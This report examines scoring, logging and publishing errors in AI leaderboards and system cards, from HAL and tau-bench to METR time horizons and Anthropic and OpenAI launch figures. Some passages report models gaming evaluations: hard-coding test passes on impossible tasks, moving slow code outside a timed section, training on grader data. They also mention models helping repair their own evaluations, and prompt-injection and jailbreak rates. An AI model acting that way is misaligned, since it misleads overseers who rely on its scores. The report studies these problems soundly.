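| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

The two scaffolds reversed order for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For five others, the Generalist ended up three points or less behind. These gaps could easily be due to chance, because each Generalist figure is based on 40 to 82 episodes. The effect was larger across all pairs of runs, with 48 of 351 reversing order.

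The replay method reproduced most of HAL's results on episodes it had already scored, matching 97% of Tool-Calling records and 84% of Generalist records. In nearly all the Generalist mismatches, HAL had passed the episode and the replay failed it, so the corrected figure of 43% may be slightly too low.

It is less clear how much ability the recovered passes show. Liu's figures imply that about 77 of the Generalist's 613 records changed from fail to pass. In 23 of these, the agent had made the database change that the task required, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures. Most of the others were on tasks that only require reading the database, which the lenient rule passes whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged. On the tasks that required a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* also warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have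 known problems in their scoring or wording.

HAL presented the zeros as failures to solve the task, and readers would naturally compare the two scaffolds on that basis. The zeros are therefore misleading even if ending the conversation properly counts as part of the job. The error does not undermine everything Kapoor and colleagues concluded about general-purpose scaffolds. They also found that specialised scaffolds did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

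The results left out the share of episodes that reached the scorer, which Liu calls the graded fraction. Readers would have questioned a table entry that read "accuracy 30%, graded 51%". Some developers already publish this figure. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, calls it evaluation coverage and reports 100% for its main test and 99.5% (2,062 of 2,073 episodes) for its additional experiments.

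### Scorer actions in the agent's record

HAL's airline logs also contain actions that the agents never took. The τ-bench environment adds every action it runs to a list. To calculate a score, the scorer resets the database and runs the reference solution through the same function as the agent's actions, which adds the solution's actions to the same list. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu compared the lists with the tool calls in the raw model outputs and found scorer actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record contains the complete correct sequence of actions.

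This error did not change any published accuracy, because the scorer had compared the right databases. It affects people who use the records later, for example to study how agents behave or to train new ones. When Liu replayed the stored actions exactly as listed, the result matched the recorded score in 70% of the records whose reference solution had at least two steps before the closing one. Removing the scorer's actions raised that share to 92%.

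Tagging each action as taken by the agent, the simulated user or the scorer would prevent the confusion. Without a tag, an analyst has to guess from the action's position in the list, which led to an error in Liu's first analysis. Liu counted an episode as scored only if the reference actions came at the end of the record. But when the Generalist transfers a customer, the scorer runs before the closing message, so the reference actions are in the middle. The first analysis therefore missed 73 scored episodes. The Generalist's 15 runs cover about 750 episodes, so the error would have made the graded fraction look roughly ten percentage points too low. Liu posted a correction on 2 November 2026, two months after the first report.

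### Old trajectories under new scoring code

Re-scoring stored trajectories should make old and new results comparable after a benchmark changes. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command for this, and Liu used it to test three changes.

The first was a fix to the scoring of banking tasks. Sierra Research, which maintains the benchmark, published banking scores from before and after the fix and announced that they were not comparable. Liu found that the fix turned some failures into passes and no passes into failures. It still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions, and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The new ranking is presumably more accurate, so the reversals show how much the old fault had distorted the ranking.

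Sierra gave less warning about the airline tasks. An earlier release changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks, and Sierra listed the fixes in the changelog without saying that they affected comparisons with older results. Liu re-scored four older files under the new criteria. The verdict changed in 77 of 800 episodes, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

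The largest change came from a bug in the telecom tasks. In some of these, the agent works in "solo mode", without a simulated user, and operates the user's tools itself. The command detects solo mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four of the stored files have a slightly different name. For those files, the command rebuilt the environment without the user's tools. Each attempt to use one of those tools produced a "not found" message, and the command issued a warning and continued. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, so the name check is almost certainly the cause.

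The airline and telecom figures come from Liu's own re-scoring of stored files. They show how badly re-scoring can go wrong, but not that it has corrupted a published ranking. There is no sign that the collapsed telecom scores ever appeared on the official leaderboard.

Liu recommends printing the version of the scoring code and task data beside every score, and listing the verdicts that changed whenever someone re-scores old files. The version number would have revealed the airline problem. For the telecom bug, it is more useful to report the share of replayed tool calls whose results differ from the original record, and Liu wants the re-scoring command to stop when that share gets too high. The newest release of τ²-bench partly addresses this by keeping scores from incompatible versions on separate tabs.

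### Notes beside unchanged figures

Liu reported the three HAL errors to the maintainers on 3 September 2026. They replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three on their own archive. They had already added notes to the leaderboard, dated 5 October, telling readers that nested logging doubled some costs, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and that users of the trajectories should remove the reference actions.

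In mid-November, the home page of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) still gave the leading airline agents the same accuracies and costs as in March, before Liu's report. HAL's team had archived the code in July and stopped adding new models, and it has not recalculated the costs. People who downloaded the logs earlier, or copied a number into a paper, will not see the notes. Liu therefore proposes adding a machine-readable erratum to the dataset, listing the affected records and explaining how to correct them.

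HAL has handled other errors differently. It removed a third airline scaffold after finding that its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, it shows two scores for Claude Opus 4.5, 77.8% from the automatic scorer and 95.5% after people corrected scoring errors by hand. The scores on that page are consistent with 45 tasks, so the corrections would have changed eight verdicts. Showing both scores is more informative than adding a note, but no other row has a hand-checked score. Claude Opus 4.5 leads second place by 16 points on automatic scores, and by 33 if its hand-corrected score is compared with the other model's automatic one.

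The τ²-bench problems have had less attention. By 3 November the maintainers had not replied to Liu's report, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode bug was still waiting for approval.

### Do safety tests have the same errors?

Liu expects more errors of this kind on agent leaderboards that nobody has recalculated, partly because a search of only a few days found four. According to Liu, each came from sensible components that did not fit together, such as a rule for ending episodes and a scaffold that ends them in its own way, and other agent tests combine components in the same way. Liu also cites the Rollout Cards project, which found that none of 50 code repositories reported failed or skipped runs.

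That is a good reason to look for such errors, but it doesn't show how common they are. Neither leaderboard measures safety, and the two were not a random sample, because Liu could audit only leaderboards that publish their logs. Even in a random sample of two, finding errors on both would be consistent with a true rate as low as 22%. Three of the four cases also involve τ-bench or its successor, so they are better evidence about one family of benchmarks than about agent tests in general.

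The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, the software that runs the Inspect Evals collection. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) covers eleven releases between 6 and 31 October and provides independent evidence of faults resembling several that Liu found. Inspect had undercounted usage when one call led to several billed requests. A limit reached inside one tool could end a whole episode, and logged messages could change if the agent edited them later. A cancelled run could lose an episode that had already been scored. Simultaneous requests for different Hugging Face models could all use the first model requested. The changelog does not show how many results these faults affected, and some may have occurred only in unusual set-ups.

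AgentDojo is a safety test with much the same design as τ-bench. It measures whether prompt injection can hijack an agent, and its scorer checks the state of the simulated environment afterwards. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* compares its results with the original leaderboard. Attacks on GPT-4o succeed 47.7% of the time on the original and 31.4% (±1.5 points) in the Inspect version, though GPT-4o completes almost the same share of ordinary tasks under attack in both (50.1% and 49.4%). Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeed 7.3% of the time on the original and 8.5% in the Inspect version. Claude looks safer than GPT-4o in both, but by 40 points on the original and only 23 in the Inspect version.

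Inspect Evals gives no cause for the difference, which need not be a bookkeeping error. The Inspect version uses its own program to run the agent and supports only one version of the tasks. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a separate adaptation by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, fixed some bugs in the original tasks, so similar fixes could also have contributed. A safety claim that quotes an AgentDojo attack rate needs to name the version. Inspect Evals makes this distinction for its adaptation of τ²-bench, warning that its banking results are not directly comparable with the official ones.

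HAL's own group has used τ-bench to measure safety. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) used a language model to check airline and other customer service runs for breaches of the benchmark's rules and judge how serious they were. If the model worked from HAL's stored action lists, it could have counted the scorer's actions for or against the agent, though nothing suggests that it used those lists. CVE-Bench and the exploit tasks in EVMbench also depend on what an agent did to a running system, so their scoring could similarly miss episodes or misread the final state.

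In these tests, a missing score stored as zero would usually make a model look safer than it is. On AgentDojo, a zero attack score means the hijacking failed, and on CVE-Bench, a zero means the agent could not break in. A refusal test that stores blank responses as failures makes a model look less safe than it is. *From Evidence to Action* avoids both biases by never treating an unscored run as a refusal or as a successful decision not to act.

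## Errors in calculating and publishing the reported figures

After a scorer marks a model's responses, someone has to combine the marks into a headline figure and publish it. A mistake in the formula can distort the result for every model on a chart, while a copying error usually affects a single number or label. The evidence about this stage comes from a measure that helps researchers judge how far AI agents can work on their own, and from developers' corrections to their system cards and launch announcements. It concerns safety more directly than most of the audits described so far.

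### METR's time-horizon correction

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The test's tasks, of which there are about 230, are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it prioritises evaluations that feed into assessments of autonomy-related risk.

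METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls as the task length, t, increases:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the model's chances drop as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For each model, a program should choose the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program maximised a different quantity:

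10 × log-likelihood − β²

The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, a technique called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise. But METR found no good reason to push the slope towards zero and calls the term a mistake. The program now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

The program penalized steep slopes, so it fitted curves slightly flatter than the data supported. If a strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, flattening the slope from 0.6 to 0.55 raises its 50% horizon from 10.1 hours to 12.4, because the curve falls from 80% to 50% more gradually. For a weak model that passes only 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 6.0 minutes to 4.8. The penalty therefore also exaggerated how fast horizons had grown. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by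 up to 20%, about a third of one doubling.

The 80% horizon depends even more on the slope. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6. If the 50% horizon stays at 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 71 minutes and a slope of 0.5 gives 45 minutes. The mistaken penalty generally lowered 80% horizons, which made recent models look less capable on that measure even though it raised their 50% horizons.

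The error was modest compared with METR's other sources of uncertainty. The confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, so a 12-hour horizon could plausibly be 6 to 24 hours. Even a 20% correction would lower a 15-hour estimate only to 12 hours, well inside that range. Several defensible analysis choices change the estimates more. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

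The curve can also give odd results when the program has no mistakes. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a pass. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the program could fit a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve at long task lengths. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

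A formula error matters even when the intervals are wide, and the intervals could not have revealed this one. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, and every fit included the penalty. As with HAL's doubled costs, the underlying records were sound, so METR could correct the figures without retesting any model. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. It recorded the change in one line of its public update log and explained the cause and size in a separate post.

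### Claude Opus 4's "Impossible Tasks" scores

The largest known correction to a safety score in a system card concerns a test of cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes coding tasks that no program can honestly complete, for example because a test is faulty or a component is missing. A classifier counts how often a model cheats by writing special code just to make the tests pass. Anthropic ran the tasks with and without a prompt telling the model to write a general solution, avoid hard-coded answers and report any faulty test.

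Anthropic first reported that, with the prompt, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 cheated 10% of the time. The corrected rates are 19% and 7%, so Opus 4 cheated almost four times as often as first reported, and more often than Sonnet 4. Without the prompt, both models cheated 51% of the time in the corrected results. In a footnote, Anthropic calls the original Opus 4 figure an error but does not explain what went wrong.

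Anthropic corrected the table but not the caption, which still wrongly ranks Opus 4 first on this test and suggests that it may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. The caption also puts the benefit of the prompt at more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, while the corrected table gives 2.7-fold and 7.3-fold.

Anthropic first published the correct figures on 5 August, in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, and updated the original card on 2 September. For the four weeks in between, the two documents gave different rates for the same models.

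### Corrections in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic puts a dated changelog at the front of many of its system cards. The table lists the main corrections in the *System Card* for six releases: Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). It also lists corrections in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview. The table omits spelling, formatting and minor wording changes.

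| Document | Date | What changed | Size | About safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September 2025 | Cheating rates on impossible coding tasks, with the warning prompt | Opus 4: 5% to 19%; Sonnet 4: 10% to 7% | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Chart for ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle test, showed scores from the wrong set of puzzles | Not given | No |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Wrong account of which puzzles the model had trained on | No score | No |
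| Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | Score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images | 70.7% to 70.6% | No |
| Opus 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, after a new search for cheating | 53.1% to 53.0% | No |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | Scores on BrowseComp, a web search test, after a new search for cheating | 83.97% to 83.73%; 86.81% to 86.57% | No |
| Mythos Preview | 8 April 2026 | A quotation from Opus 4.6 appeared under Mythos Preview's name | No score | No |
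| Mythos Preview | 8 April 2026 | Findings from an outside study of the model's welfare did not match the study's latest version | No score | No (model welfare) |
| Mythos Preview risk report | 10 April 2026 | Simulated attacks had tested one key part of the monitoring system, not all of it | No score | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 3 June 2026 | Limit on the text a model could use in one test: "1M" became "unlimited" | Setting only | Probably not |
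| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June 2026 | Charts in three sections carried the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable" | Labels only | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June 2026 | Effort level of the best run on Vending-Bench, a business simulation: "max" became "high" | Setting only | No |

Two more Anthropic documents from the same period, the Opus 4.1 addendum and the card for Claude Opus 5, came out without a changelog. Of the eight cards, six have a changelog, three list a corrected score or chart of scores, and one lists a corrected safety score. Anthropic also published other cards in these months, including those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so three in eight is only a rough estimate of how often its cards list such corrections. Comparing that rate with OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's would require a similar check of their cards.

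The share of wrong numbers is much lower than the share of affected cards. The corrections cover six scores and one chart, whereas the summary table of the Opus 4.6 card alone contains 52 scores. Known errors are probably well under 1% of the figures Anthropic published, although this counts only mistakes that the company found and chose to list. Most of the corrected scores changed very little. The MMMU-Pro correction probably concerns Opus 4.5, which the card includes for comparison and lists at 70.6% in the summary table.

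Corrections to scores on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, show that the method of correction can matter more than the error. Using a better detector, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had sometimes reached the answer in a way the test's makers did not intend. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong without rerunning the questions. In the multi-agent test, it found 11 such answers, blocked the leaked material and reran the questions, and the agents got eight right. Each score fell by 0.24 points, but the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 if Anthropic had simply marked all 11 answers wrong. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setup, so other scores on the same chart may still include such answers.

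The Opus 4.5 correction was more serious than the size column indicates. The original chart showed scores on ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles, and the card stated that the model had trained only on the public training puzzles. Anthropic had actually mixed the two public sets and trained on part of the mixture, so high scores on the public test puzzles could have come partly from training on them. The replacement chart uses a restricted set of puzzles that the model had not trained on.

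Some of the corrections without numbers also affect how readers interpret results. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, so a chart with the wrong name misleads readers about whether those safeguards were on. The risk report on Mythos Preview originally implied that attackers had tested the whole monitoring system, when they had tested only one part. That correction is arguably the second most important in the table, because it weakens a claim about how well a safeguard works.

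### Documents without a changelog

A developer can appear to make no mistakes by not disclosing the ones it finds. Suppose one company makes ten errors, finds five and lists all five. Another makes twenty, finds ten and replaces the affected pages without saying so. The first company has five publicly known errors and the second has none, so a long changelog may reflect thorough checking as much as frequent mistakes.

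The launch version of the Opus 4.6 card has no changelog, but Anthropic later corrected four of its scores. The Opus 5 card has no changelog either, but it may still contain errors, and Anthropic can add a changelog if it corrects them. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview quotation within a day, but took more than two months to publish the right cheating rates for Opus 4.

A changelog can also be incomplete. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) even when they could take in a million. It reran a set of AI research tests for Opus 4.6 and printed the updated scores in a table in the Mythos Preview card. The tests are meant to detect abilities that could make a model more dangerous, and a limit like this could hide those abilities. Anthropic states that the new scores do not alter its earlier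 conclusions, but the table doesn't mark which scores changed or give the old values.

Other errors remain in corrected versions. Anthropic's card reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.524 on a test of unusual biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons, but it then credits the increase to Opus 4.5. The mistake was still there on 6 March. The 11 June version of the Fable 5 card contains the mismatch between "low" and "very low" alignment risk described in the first section.

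Opus 4.6's comparison score in the Mythos Preview system card may have changed by about 24 points after launch. On launch day, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* (be7a, 2026) copied its score on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad as 42.3%. A later unofficial summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives 66.2% and mentions a second round of corrections on 14 April. If both copies are accurate, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which scored 97.6%, shrank from 55 points to 31. The summary also mentions an unlimited thinking budget for Opus 4.6, so the change may reflect different test settings rather than a typing error.

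### The GPT-6 Astra launch figures

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune report, compares copies of the post that the Internet Archive saved. The table shows the clearest changes. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model, and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's latest at the time.

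| Result | First version | Later that afternoon | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

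OpenAI's spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the post would give its best estimate of how the models people can use perform. OpenAI first blamed the withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures.

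Random variation between runs is a poor explanation for the hallucination rates. Two new runs would be unlikely to produce exactly 4.2% and 12.2% again, so OpenAI probably switched between two stored sets of results. It is unclear which set matches OpenAI's description of the test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the Astra system card gives hardly any details of this test and omits even the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how much the rate should vary by chance.

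The mathematics scores are easier to interpret. Every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 41. The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, so the scores may exclude two. If the total is 41, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, while Sol went from 34 to 33 and back to 34. Four problems are worth almost ten percentage points, and two runs of the same model could differ by that much. However, Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself, so it may have copied Fable 5.1's scores from different sources or from runs at different effort levels.

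Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility that a company reruns its tests under different conditions and keeps the best results. Some of the changes fit that pattern, such as the rise in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9% and in its score on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. Other changes do not fit it, because OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health benchmark by 1.5 and 1.9 points, and within a day it reversed the change that had halved Astra's hallucination rate.

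These changes were discovered only because the Internet Archive had saved the page several times that afternoon. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late adjustments are common before a launch and that companies should report what changed when they revise a score. A dated changelog would do this and would also help people who had already copied a number, since a leaderboard that accepts developers' figures without checking them may keep showing an old one.

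### Copying errors and changed settings

Under the test in the first section, when a figure changes after publication, the original was a bookkeeping error only if it did not match the settings the document described. If it did match, the developer may have chosen a different setting for the new figure.

The misattributed quotation and the charts with the wrong model name are copying errors. So is the wrong token limit in the Opus 4.8 card. The score beside it did not change, but anyone who repeated the test with the stated limit would have used the wrong setting. The ExploitBench case is closer to a changed setting. OpenAI considered restoring Sol's score of 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Both scores may be accurate, but only the 5.5% describes the product. The changes to the hallucination rates and to Fable 5.1's mathematics score remain unclassified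 because OpenAI did not explain them individually.

Test settings can change a result far more than most copying errors do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, found that Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one. In one of Anthropic's AI research tests, where a model tries to make code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the usual scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Only the second result exceeds the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic estimates would take a human expert about 40 hours.

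A table can hide such differences even when all its numbers are correct. In the Opus 4.6 card, the summary table compares Claude's 65.4% on Terminal-Bench with 64.7% for "GPT-5.2". The text gives 64.7% as the score of GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, on OpenAI's own scaffold. On the scaffold that Anthropic used for Claude, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5%. Claude's lead is 0.7 points if GPT-5.2-Codex uses OpenAI's scaffold and 7.9 points if both models use the same scaffold. The same card gives Claude's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 68.8% in the summary table and 69.17% in the text. These are probably results at different effort levels, but a reader could easily mistake one for a typo.

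### Evaluation integrity under time pressure

Developers increasingly use AI models to build and repair the tests that produce these figures. Anthropic acknowledges in section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 card that it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could use this access to influence its own scores. Anthropic also warns that, as schedules tighten, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

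Anthropic doubts that this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence came from evaluations the model may have helped repair. Tests by outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, provide a partial check. The more ordinary danger is that a model with no bad intentions makes a mistake in the scoring code and a hurried engineer approves it, though Anthropic does not report that this happened.

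For the first time, Anthropic had Claude compare different models' results on the tests of AI research ability, and it found failures in grading and validation, among other gaps. Anthropic believes these faults do not affect its overall picture of the model, because it runs each test 30 times and usually reports the highest score. Reporting the highest score protects against faults that lower scores, but it makes faults that raise them more harmful. If a fault inflates 2% of runs, there is a 45% chance that it affects at least one of 30 runs, and an inflated score may well become the published result.

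In one speed test, Mythos Preview inflated its result by moving the slow part of a calculation outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the runs with validation problems, and people checked every run that produced a top score, which is a sensible safeguard when a figure depends on a single run.

Because the models now pass most of these automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The card reports that none of 16 participants thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But two had initially answered that it already could, and three that it probably could with better tools. Anthropic contacted those five, and each either had been judging a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

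Anthropic discloses the follow-up, so the zero is not a bookkeeping error. But Anthropic describes contacting only the five who gave the worrying answer, so any misunderstandings among the other 11 would have stayed in the count. In the equivalent survey for Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic did not follow up on those answers, so the two surveys do not show whether staff opinion had changed.

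## When an error changes a score, a ranking or a safety decision

Most errors in an answer key change scores by a few points without changing how models rank. Simple algebra shows when the effects are larger. The evidence on rankings comes from tests of general ability, mainly database queries and image recognition, so it applies to safety leaderboards only by analogy. The evidence on judges and release thresholds is mostly about safety.

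### The effect of wrong keys

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's items have wrong keys. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, and its answers match the wrong keys with probability m. Its observed score is

S = (1 − e)a + em

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers 90% of the sound items correctly and matches 10% of the wrong keys scores 86%, four points below its accuracy on sound items. A model with the same accuracy on sound items that has memorised the published answers could match every wrong key and score 90.5%.

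Now suppose model 1 is more accurate than model 2 on the sound items. Model 2 still gets the higher observed score if

m₂ − m₁ > (a₁ − a₂) × (1 − e)/e

With 5% wrong keys, (1 − e)/e is 19, so to overturn a true lead of one percentage point, the weaker model must match wrong keys more than 19 percentage points more often than the stronger one. On a 500-item test, that means at least five more matches among the 25 wrong keys. If each model independently matches a wrong key 10% of the time, the weaker model will get at least five more matches by chance less than 2% of the time.

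| Item error rate | Extra matching needed to overturn a one-point lead | Largest lead that wrong keys could overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 points | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 19 points | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 11.1 points |
| 37% | 1.7 points | 58.7 points |

The last column assumes the extreme case, in which the weaker model matches every wrong key and the stronger one matches none.

### Shared errors and errors tied to one model

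If two models match wrong answer keys equally often, they gain the same amount from those matches, so the gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − e, where e is the share of keys that are wrong. Wrong keys in FrontierMath could therefore lower every score without changing the ranking.

Lucky guesses don't reverse the order on average either. Suppose a model on a four-option test knows the true answers to the miskeyed questions at the same rate, a, as on the other questions, and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random. It then matches the wrong key (1 − a)/3 of the time. On the miskeyed questions, a model that is one point weaker therefore gains only a third of a point, far less than the 19 points it needs to make up the difference.

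A ranking reversal therefore usually requires a systematic difference between the models. For example, one may have memorised the answer key, or learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

Scoring faults that affect only one model do much more harm, because they can occur on every item. If a scorer rejects 1 in 80 of the correct answers from a model that gets 80% right, the model loses one point, enough to cancel a one-point lead over a rival whose answers are scored correctly. On HAL, the unscored episodes came mostly from one scaffold and accounted for its whole 13-point deficit.

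*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared methods of attacking a model's safeguards, including best-of-N, which tries many variations of a request. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the strongest attack, but it had the lowest success rate after a correction for false alarms. Testers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any response as harmful, so each extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, 100 harmless responses have an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

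### Crowded leaderboards and high scores

Wrong answer keys matter more when models score near the top of the scale. Two models that both answer over 95% of sound items correctly are less than five points apart on those items, so 5% wrong keys could in principle reverse their order. With that error rate, wrong keys would cause 84% of the recorded failures of a model that answers 99% of sound items correctly and never matches a wrong key. The ranking of such models depends heavily on which ones happen to match the wrong keys. Corrections to GSM8K, where leading models score very high, changed the order of models.

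*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared model rankings based on expert and crowd annotators' choices between pairs of responses. On 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' choices still produced the same ranking of the six models.

That agreement was partly luck. Changing the annotators shifted the gap between two models by a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and one neighbouring pair was only 0.8 points apart, so it had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha then estimated the chance that at least one model would change places if models were spread evenly over the same range of scores. It was 28% with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent across models, which Jha could check on only six. The shifts came from disagreements between people, not bookkeeping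 errors, but label errors of the same size would have the same effect.

Many leaderboards are crowded enough that an error could change the ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to test how much the ranking depended on the choice of tasks. It placed 13 models in the leading group, and either of the two leaders could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth. That uncertainty comes only from the choice of tasks and doesn't account for faulty ones.

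### Database queries in BIRD

BIRD tests whether AI systems can turn questions in plain English into database queries. One of its questions is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the answer key also includes kindergarten.

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 37% of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's public development set are flawed (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). The team had four AI models write their own queries, trained a detector on the disagreements, and used 200 hand-checked questions to correct for the detector's mistakes. The estimate covers a version that BIRD's maintainers had already revised in November 2025. Of the 68 errors the team had found in its random sample of 200, 47 remained after the revision. Not all such flaws are bookkeeping errors. In a separate hand-checked set, 134 of 166 flaws were wrong queries, and the rest included ambiguous questions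 and inconsistent data.

The team then asked how far these flaws could move the gap between two systems. Correcting one question changes the gap by at most two marks, when one system gains a mark and the other loses one. If all 564 flawed questions had this maximum effect, each equally likely to favour either system, the standard deviation of the change would be

2 × √564 / 1,534 = 3.10 percentage points

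For 95% confidence that one system is really ahead, its lead would have to be 1.645 times as large, or 5.09 points. The top-ranked system did not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

This calculation is cautious because most corrections will not help one system and hurt the other. If only a third of the flawed questions changed the gap, by one mark each, the standard deviation would be 0.9 points and the required lead about 1.5. Leading systems on BIRD are typically one to three points apart, so some of those leads would be meaningful. But the calculation also assumes that corrections favour neither system on average. If one system tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, corrections will consistently favour the other, and the gap could move by more than 5.09 points.

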